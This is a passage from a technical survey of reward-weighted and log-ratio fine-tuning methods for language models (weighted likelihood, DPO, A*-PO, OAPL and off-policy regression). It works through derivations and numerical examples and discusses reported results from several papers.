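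The penalty has no counterpart in the tilted policy, whose weights are never negative. If the advantages are small compared with β, the difference between the two weights is about 2A_i/(nβ), which is proportional to the advantage, as in an ordinary policy gradient. The success of wd1 is therefore better evidence for pushing down bad responses than for exponential weights. DAR succeeded with positive weights alone, but it trained a conventional model whose probabilities are exact, so the failure of positive weights alone in *wd1* may be partly due to the approximate likelihood.

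### Whose policy is tilted

DAR and wd1 train the model on responses it generated itself. If the responses come from people or another model, weighted likelihood tilts the policy that produced them, not the trained model's initial policy, because the loss does not include the probabilities the trained model started with.

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time and a stronger model does so 90% of the time. Each correct response gets six times the weight of a wrong one in training. If the weaker model is trained on its own responses, it ends up answering correctly 60% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.38 from its starting point. If it is trained on the stronger model's responses, it ends up at 98%, with a divergence of 0.05 from the stronger model and 1.49 from its own starting point. The KL penalty in the derivation applies only to the divergence from the stronger model.

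Padarha (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation*, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter student model on the responses of a larger teacher, Qwen2.5-7B. The teacher writes eight responses per prompt, and fixed rules score each for correctness, length and format. The student learns with group-softmax weights and an extra penalty on wrong answers. On GSM8K, it scored 91.5%, compared with 88.6% for the teacher and 72.9% for a student trained only on the teacher's best response to each prompt. On OPEN-S1, a set of harder problems, the weighted student scored 22.8%, the teacher 26.0% and the best-response student 14.7%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, the weighted student scored 23.6%, below the best-response student's 30.1%.

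The comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights, because the weighted student also trained on eight times as many responses and with the penalty on wrong answers. Two details also change the target. Padarha averages the loss over the tokens of each response, so the log-likelihood of a 100-token response counts four times as much as that of a 400-token response with the same weight. It also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which gives each prompt its own temperature, proportional to the spread of its rewards. When all eight responses are correct, differences in length and format therefore get as much emphasis as the difference between right and wrong gets in other groups.

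*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to ask for missing information before it answers. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the next question. At each state, GLM-5.1, a stronger model with access to what the user has left out, proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them. Each question's reward combines the information it obtains with the estimated quality of the final answer. To compute the advantage A, the method subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then trains Qwen3.5-27B with weights exp(A/β).

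The paper's Appendix H derives this loss from the KL-regularized objective, with an acknowledged approximation. The derivation requires samples from the reference policy, which the appendix presents as the policy to stay close to, but the questions come from GLM-5.1. Zhang and colleagues argue that the weights make the approximation practical because they reduce the influence of low-advantage candidates. But the weights depend only on the advantage, so a useful question that Qwen would almost never have asked still gets a high weight. An exact correction would multiply each weight by the ratio of Qwen's original probability for the question to GLM's. DAR's anchor is a partial correction of this kind. For whole sentences, these ratios can vary over many orders of magnitude, so the correction might leave only a few examples with non-negligible weight.

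The paper also states that the model does not learn by distillation. But without the correction, the loss has GLM's policy as its reference, so this is distillation with weights. The results are consistent with that reading. The table shows how often each model asked a question:

| Model | Goal unclear | Goal and most details missing | Nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
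| Fine-tuned on the best conversations, unweighted | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Trained with exponential weights | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Most of the gain came from the data, and the weighting added about six points. The weighting also improved the final answers, which scored 0.64 and 0.67 on the two kinds of incomplete query, compared with 0.60 and 0.63 for the unweighted model. These scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how well an answer covers what the user wanted.

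When every candidate question is equally uninformative, equal rewards give each one an advantage of zero and a weight of 1, so training makes them all more likely. Tang and colleagues set out to fix this problem. Zhang and colleagues instead say that the group comparison discourages asking in this case, and they credit it for the low rate of unnecessary questions. That low rate probably comes from the training conversations, since unweighted fine-tuning also rarely led to unnecessary questions.

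### Why the loss has no KL term

None of these losses contains a separate KL penalty, because the penalty already produces the exponential weight and the reference probabilities in the closed-form solution (Appendix H). A model that matches π* exactly is as far from the reference as β allows, so another penalty would penalize the same divergence twice.

The trained model stays near the reference only because the training examples come from the reference, and only if there are enough examples and the model does not overfit them. Suppose the data contain one 200-token response for a prompt, and the reference gave each token a probability of 0.7. For any β, the weighted likelihood for this prompt is highest when the model gives that response with certainty. The KL divergence from the reference is then 200 × log(1/0.7), or about 71. In practice, the learning rate, the number of gradient steps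 and the number of trainable parameters determine how far the policy moves. The loss also has no term that keeps the model's behavior stable on prompts outside the data.

MPO limits the fitting step directly, and DAR collects new responses after every four gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues instead make three passes over a fixed data set and train only small adapters, which are low-rank additions to the model's weight matrices. The trained model matched or slightly exceeded the original on all six benchmarks of coding, mathematics and general knowledge. They attribute this partly to their method, which they say stays close to the reference policy. However, the benchmarks do not measure KL divergence, and the loss does not limit the distance from Qwen. The small adapters and the varied training topics are more likely reasons.

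### Ordinary fine-tuning as reward weighting

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* tests what happens to a weighted loss with and without a KL term. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) begin by relating ordinary fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. Let the reward be 1 if a response is the recorded correct one and 0 otherwise, and let c be the probability that μ, the source of the demonstrations, earns a reward of 1. The expected reward of π_θ is the average of (π_θ/μ) r over responses from μ. Since u ≥ 1 + log u for any positive u,

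J(π_θ) ≥ c [1 + average of log(π_θ/μ) over the successful responses].

Only log π_θ depends on the parameters, so maximizing the right-hand side is the same as fine-tuning on the successful responses. The two sides are equal when π_θ = μ, but the gap grows as the model improves. If μ succeeds 20% of the time and π_θ always succeeds, the true reward is 1 and the bound is 0.2 × (1 + log 5), or about 0.52. The published proposition omits the terms that do not depend on θ, which leaves an average log-probability times c on the right-hand side. This product is never positive, so the inequality is true but gives no information about the reward.

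Zhu and colleagues call their framework reward-weighted regression (RWR), but it uses the rewards themselves as weights, without an exponential, as does the version of RWR that Štrupl and colleagues analyzed. When rewards are 0 or 1, this has the same effect as exponential weighting in the limit β → 0, where only successful responses keep any weight. Fine-tuning on correct responses therefore targets the zero-temperature tilt of the process that wrote them. The KL divergence of this tilt from that process is log(1/c), where c is the probability that the process writes a correct response. Because the reward requires an exact match, an equally good answer in different words gets a reward of 0.

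They use this framework to analyze dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which weights each example by the probability that the current model gives it. Their theorem states that DFT maximizes a strictly tighter bound than ordinary fine-tuning, but the proof leaves out terms that depend on the weights. The complete bound for ordinary fine-tuning is exact when π_θ = μ, so no other bound can be strictly tighter there.

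Their practical finding does not depend on the theorem. DFT gives more weight to examples that the model already finds likely, which makes them likelier still, and during medical training the model drifted far from its starting point. Anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) adds an explicit penalty, λ KL(μ₀‖π_θ), to DFT. The table shows average accuracy after training on 10,000 examples, for LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics:

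| Method | Medical | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.4% | 12.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 16.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with KL penalty | 31.0% | 16.8% |
| DFT | 29.2% | 27.8% |
| ASFT | 42.0% | 28.8% |

The penalty raised DFT's medical score by almost 13 points but did not help ordinary fine-tuning. Its effect in mathematics was small, and DFT scored slightly higher than ASFT with 30,000 examples. Exponentiated-advantage weights do not depend on the model's own confidence, so they lack DFT's feedback loop and may cause less drift. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence that methods using these weights need an anchor.

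An anchor also requires the starting model's probabilities, which weighted likelihood alone does not need. Keeping a second copy of the model in memory raised ASFT's memory requirement from 39 to 88 gigabytes. A version with adapters, which can be switched off to recover the starting model, needed 41 gigabytes and scored 39.5% on the medical questions. Methods that match log-ratios, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), need the same probabilities.

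## DPO, A*-PO and OAPL: matching the log-ratio instead of weighting examples

Weighted likelihood uses the tilted policy as a distribution to imitate, but the formula can also serve as an equation. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives, for every response y to a prompt x,

β log(π*(y|x)/μ(y|x)) = r(x,y) − β log Z(x).

In the three-response example with β = 1, log Z is 1.03, so the log-ratios of the tilted policy are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. A model that satisfies the equation for every response is the tilted policy, so a learner can compute a target for each response's log-ratio and move the model's log-ratio up or down toward it. The difficulty is again the normalizer Z(x), which DPO removes by subtraction and A*-PO and OAPL estimate from a few responses.

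### DPO: subtracting one response from another

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from data in which a person has seen two responses to a prompt and chosen one. Subtracting the equation for y₂ from the equation for y₁ cancels Z(x):

β log(π*(y₁|x)/μ(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/μ(y₂|x)) = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice, a person prefers y₁ with probability σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Replacing the reward difference with the left-hand side expresses this probability through π* and μ alone. DPO then puts the trainable model in place of π* and maximizes the likelihood of the recorded choices, which means minimizing

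−Σ log σ(m), with m = β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/μ(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/μ(y_l|x)).

Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and m is the margin between them. In the example, people would choose the best response over the worst 88% of the time, so a model fitted to many such choices reaches a margin of 2 for that pair. Comparisons with the middle response determine the other margins, and the fitted policy is again (0.18, 0.29, 0.53).

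The usual alternative is to train a reward model on the comparisons and then train the policy against it by reinforcement learning. DPO skips both steps because β log(π_θ/μ) is itself a reward function. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the tilted policy, and DPO's reward function is the one with the constant chosen so that Z(x) = 1.

Each training step raises log π_θ(y_w|x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l|x), both in proportion to βσ(−m). This factor is 0.5β at the start and 0.05β at a margin of 3, so a pair has little influence once its margin is large. Rafailov and colleagues report that training without this factor can cause the model to degenerate.

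The target depends on choices being noisy. If each pair appears only once, with one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. How far the model moves then depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as β.

One of the original tests of DPO was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier supplying both the comparisons and the scores. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters.

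### What the comparisons leave open

DPO's margin depends only on the two responses in a pair. If people compare only the best and the worst of the three responses, the loss is at its minimum whenever the best is 2.96 times as likely as the worst. The tilted policy meets this condition, but so does a policy that gives the middle response 99% and the best one 0.7%. The second policy scores lower on the KL-regularized objective, but DPO's loss is the same for both because the reference probabilities appear only inside the margin.

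*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this kind of outcome, in which the loss falls steadily while the preferred responses become less likely, likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability goes to equally good responses, but sometimes it goes to responses with the opposite meaning. The paper finds such cases even when training on a single prompt with one-token responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen and rejected responses both lost much of their probability after DPO, including on test data. It attributes this largely to the similarity of the two responses in a typical pair, which makes it hard to lower the probability of one without lowering that of the other.

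A different problem arises when no setting of the parameters can match all the reward differences. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) writes DPO's objective as a sum of KL divergences between the true and fitted choice probabilities, each multiplied by the number of times the pair occurs in the data. The solution therefore depends on how often people compared each pair. In the earlier one-parameter model, suppose the rewards for the second prompt are 10 and 14 and β = 1. With equal numbers of comparisons for the two prompts, DPO gives response A a probability of 37%, the same as the forward projection. With nine times as many comparisons for the second prompt, it gives 9%.

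### Estimating the normalizer from a group

If each response has a numerical reward, the learner can regress the log-ratio on its target, minimizing

(β log(π_θ(y|x)/μ(y|x)) − Â(x,y))²,

where Â is the reward minus an estimate of β log Z(x). The quantity β log Z(x) is the soft value, written V*(x), and r − V* is the optimal advantage.

An early version of this approach, advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), uses the approximation Z = 1 discussed earlier. According to a review by appliedAI, this approximation is doubtful at β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments. The APA paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, notes that when AWR is used online, it tilts the latest policy in every round, so its target keeps moving, whereas APA always tilts the initial model.

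The alternative is to sample G responses from the reference and average:

V̂(x) = β log[(1/G) Σ_i exp(r_i/β)].

Suppose a group of four responses has rewards (1, 0, 0, 0) and β = 0.1. The average of the exponentials is (e¹⁰ + 3)/4, or about 5,507, so V̂ is about 0.861. The correct response has an advantage of 0.139 and each wrong one has −0.861. Dividing by β gives target log-ratios of +1.39 and −8.61, which would make the correct response four times as likely and each wrong one about 5,500 times less likely. If all four responses have the same reward, every target is zero and the loss, unlike weighted likelihood, doesn't change the model.

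In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this estimate in A*-PO. Before training, they draw eight responses per prompt from the reference model and compute V̂ once. During training, they sample one new response per prompt from the current model and take gradient steps on the squared loss.

Because the responses are sampled from the current π_θ, the average gradient of this loss is 2β² times the gradient of KL(π_θ‖π*), so A*-PO performs the reverse-KL projection. An error in V̂(x) makes the gradient noisier but doesn't change its average, because the error adds to that average only a multiple of the average gradient of log π_θ, which is zero for responses sampled from π_θ.

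In practice A*-PO uses two temperatures, 0.5 for estimating V* and 0.001 for the regression. If one of the eight reference responses is correct, the estimate at 0.5 is 0.29, so a correct response has an advantage of 0.71 and a wrong one −0.29. At 0.001 the estimate would be 0.998, leaving a correct response with an advantage of only 0.002. Dividing 0.71 by the regression temperature gives a target log-ratio of about 706, which training does not approach. The loss therefore acts mostly like a policy gradient with a precomputed baseline and a weak pull toward the reference.

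The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on competition problems. REBEL is another regression method, which uses two responses per prompt.

| Method | Accuracy on MATH500 | Training hours | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 74.4% | 20.5 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 73.2% | 20.2 | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 74.6% | 14.7 | 0.124 |
| A*-PO | 76.2% | 11.0 | 0.078 |

A*-PO's clear gains are in speed and memory. With 500 test problems, the standard error of each accuracy is about two points, and A*-PO was slightly behind the best method on the two smaller models. On longer reasoning tasks, it averaged 21.6% across four competitions, against 21.5% for PPO and 21.0% for GRPO, but trained for 49 hours instead of about 90.

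Accuracy improved with more reference responses per prompt and leveled off at about eight. Discarding the prompts for which all eight responses were wrong cut training time by 28% without lowering accuracy. Brantley and colleagues prove that A*-PO approaches the reward of π* if the model can represent π* and the reference has at least some minimum chance of solving each prompt.

### OAPL: old samples as the reference

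Large training systems often generate responses on separate machines that run an older copy of the model. Even with identical weights, the generating software and the training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. GRPO-style methods correct for the mismatch with importance weights, which are ratios of the current policy's probabilities to the generating policy's, but these weights add noise.

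Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, avoid the correction by making the older copy the reference. Their method, OAPL (Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy), uses the same squared loss as A*-PO, but μ is the copy that generated the responses, and the loss uses the probabilities it assigned to them. Every L training steps, OAPL updates the copy and discards the old responses. Like MPO, it does not penalize distance from the original model once the reference has been updated.

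For competition mathematics, Ritter and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with eight responses per prompt and L = 50. OAPL beat GRPO, which used importance weights and responses at most one step old, on all three benchmarks. Each score is the best accuracy a run reached during training, averaged over three runs. The policy's entropy collapsed under GRPO but not under OAPL, and OAPL was also more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. Training remained stable at L = 100. They chose OAPL's temperatures from four combinations and report no similar search for GRPO.

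In a programming experiment, a model trained on responses up to about 400 steps old matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder, which was trained from the same base model with GRPO. It used about 200,000 generated responses, compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. Ritter and colleagues report the best of four checkpoints, and they could not reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy. *KARL* (2026), a project that trains agents for knowledge tasks, used OAPL on large mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. Training was stable without the extra corrections that GRPO had needed on such models.

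### What the regression converges to on old samples

With old samples, errors in the baseline no longer average out. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, derive the policy to which the regression then leads. Let ρ(y) = π(y|x)/μ(y|x), and hold the advantage A(x,y) fixed. Minimizing the squared loss over samples from μ, subject to the probabilities summing to one, gives the stationarity equation

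log ρ(y) + τρ(y) = A(x,y)/β,

where τ is the rescaled Lagrange multiplier on the sum. When τ is positive, the solution is ρ = W(τ exp(A/β))/τ, where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of we^w. Sakhi and colleagues call this the Lambert-tempered policy.

The sign of τ depends on M, the average of exp(A/β) under μ:

- If M = 1, every log-ratio can reach its target, τ is zero, and the solution is the ordinary tilted policy.
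- If M > 1, the targets add up to more than the available probability. Then τ is positive and every ratio falls below exp(A/β), with the largest ratios reduced most.
- If M < 1, the targets leave probability over. Then τ is negative and every ratio rises above exp(A/β), with the largest ratios raised most. A baseline that is far too high may leave the equation with no such solution.

In the three-response example, changing only the baseline has these effects at β = 1:

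| Baseline subtracted from the reward | M | τ | Fitted policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft value plus 0.1 | 0.90 | −0.05 | (0.16, 0.28, 0.56) | 1.39 |
| Soft value, 1.03 | 1 | 0 | (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) | 1.35 |
| Mean reward, 0.70 | 1.39 | 0.21 | (0.23, 0.32, 0.45) | 1.23 |
| Mean reward minus β | 3.77 | 1.07 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.00 |

The stationarity equation also follows from penalizing KL divergence plus τ times the chi-squared divergence, which explains why a positive τ restrains large ratios. A negative τ turns the chi-squared penalty into a bonus for moving away from μ.

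With the group estimate of Z, τ is negative. The average of exp(Â/β) is exactly 1 within each group, but the same response can occur in many groups, and the regression fits the average of its advantage estimates. By Jensen's inequality, M is then at most 1, and it is below 1 whenever the estimate varies between groups.

Suppose the old policy answers a prompt correctly 25% of the time, with β = 0.1 and groups of four. Averaged over groups, the target log-ratio is 0.92 for a correct response and −5.10 for a wrong one, while the exact values are +1.39 and −8.61. M is 0.63 and τ is about −0.12. The regression gives a policy that answers correctly 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.3% for a tilt by the averaged advantages and 99.99% for the exact π*. "Sharper" therefore means sharper than the tilt by the averaged advantages, and a policy on the unstable side can still be milder than π*.

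The more serious problem is how sensitive ρ is to A/β. The derivative of ρ with respect to A/β is ρ/(1 + τρ). For the correct response in this example, that is nearly twice the derivative at τ = 0, and it grows without limit as τρ approaches −1.

This analysis explains why A*-PO and OAPL work better with a high temperature for estimating V*. As that temperature rises, V̂ approaches the group's mean reward r̄, and subtracting r̄ makes τ positive. Sakhi and colleagues propose replacing the two temperatures with the advantage r − r̄ + β and prove that τ is then at least 1.

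### Testing the shifted mean

Sakhi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with four responses per prompt and up to 4,096 tokens per response. They compared their advantage, the shifted mean, with OAPL's, using the same β for the estimate and the regression. In one test, the responses were 32 steps old and β was 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. The shifted mean was stable at all three values, but at the small ones OAPL's entropy collapsed and its reward fell. In another test, the responses were 32, 128 or 256 steps old. The shifted mean kept a reasonable entropy and reached a higher reward, while OAPL either collapsed or became erratic. They present these results only as curves.

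The experiment does not test OAPL with the two temperatures Ritter and colleagues used, 1 for the estimate and 0.001 for the regression. In a group with rewards (1, 0, 0, 0), a single temperature of 0.001 gives the correct response an advantage of 0.001 and each wrong one −0.999. The loss then lowers the probability of the three wrong responses and hardly raises that of the correct one. With the two temperatures, the advantages are 0.64 and −0.36, and with the shifted mean they are 0.75 and −0.25. The added β is negligible at this setting, so the benefit comes from subtracting the mean.

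Simulations in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) are consistent with this explanation. In at least 99.5% of steps with old samples and no importance weights, raising all advantages by a constant pulled the policy back toward the old one, and lowering them pushed it away.

### Letting the baseline follow the policy

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) show in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* how to avoid estimating Z. If an update multiplies the gradient of log π_θ by an advantage on old samples, without importance weights, then π* is a stationary point only if the baseline at π* equals the soft value. They obtain this baseline by averaging r − β log(π_θ/μ), the reward after the KL penalty, over the group. At π* this quantity is the same for every response, so each response's deviation from the average is zero.

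For the group with rewards (1, 0, 0, 0), the deviations start at 0.75 for the correct response and −0.25 for the others. With β = 0.1, they reach zero once the correct response's log-ratio exceeds the others' by 10, which is also the gap between +1.39 and −8.61. The update is equivalent to minimizing the variance of the penalized reward within each group. It therefore determines only the differences between log-ratios, as DPO does, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one sets their overall level.

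The argument requires that the same response always lead to the same outcome, so it can fail if a user or a tool replies unpredictably partway through. The basic guarantee also requires data that cover every policy the model could represent. Cao and colleagues relax this by raising all the advantages by a constant δ, which adds cloning of the data to the loss. The learned policy can then compete with any policy that the data cover well. Sakhi and colleagues' added β has the same cloning effect. But δ shrinks toward zero as the data set grows, whereas β stays fixed, so the fitted policy remains milder than π* even with exact advantages.

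### Compared with weighted likelihood

| | Weighted likelihood | DPO | A*-PO | OAPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training responses | From the reference | Compared pairs | New ones from the current model | From the older copy, which is the reference |
| Reference probabilities | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Normalizer | Omitted, or estimated within a group | Cancels | Estimated once from eight reference responses | Estimated from each group |
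| Effect on a bad response | Weight near zero | Falls relative to the preferred one | Falls toward its target | Falls toward its target |

When the author's probabilities are unknown, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference.

Log-ratio methods need these probabilities, but their equation holds for every response, regardless of its source. If the model can represent π* and the soft value is exact, regression on any samples that cover the possible responses leads to the same policy, whereas weighted likelihood tilts whichever policy generated the examples.

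Regression also gives bad responses a negative target, whereas exponential weights are always positive. For example, Zhang and colleagues keep questions that obtained no new information as negative examples in each comparison group, but their loss still trains the model slightly to ask them. With regression, however, probability taken from a bad response can go to responses that are not in the data, as in likelihood displacement.

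Training on bad responses also uses up a limited model's capacity. In the earlier two-peak example with β = 1, a single Gaussian policy fitted by weighted likelihood has an average reward of −0.55. Fitting it by regression on the same samples gives a mean of about 0.33, a standard deviation of 0.95 and a lower average reward of −0.74. Half the samples come from the bad peak at −1, and the squared loss penalizes errors in their log-ratios as much as errors in those of the good actions, whereas weighted likelihood gives them little weight. With new samples from the current policy, as in A*-PO, the regression can instead settle on the good peak at +1, as the reverse projection does.
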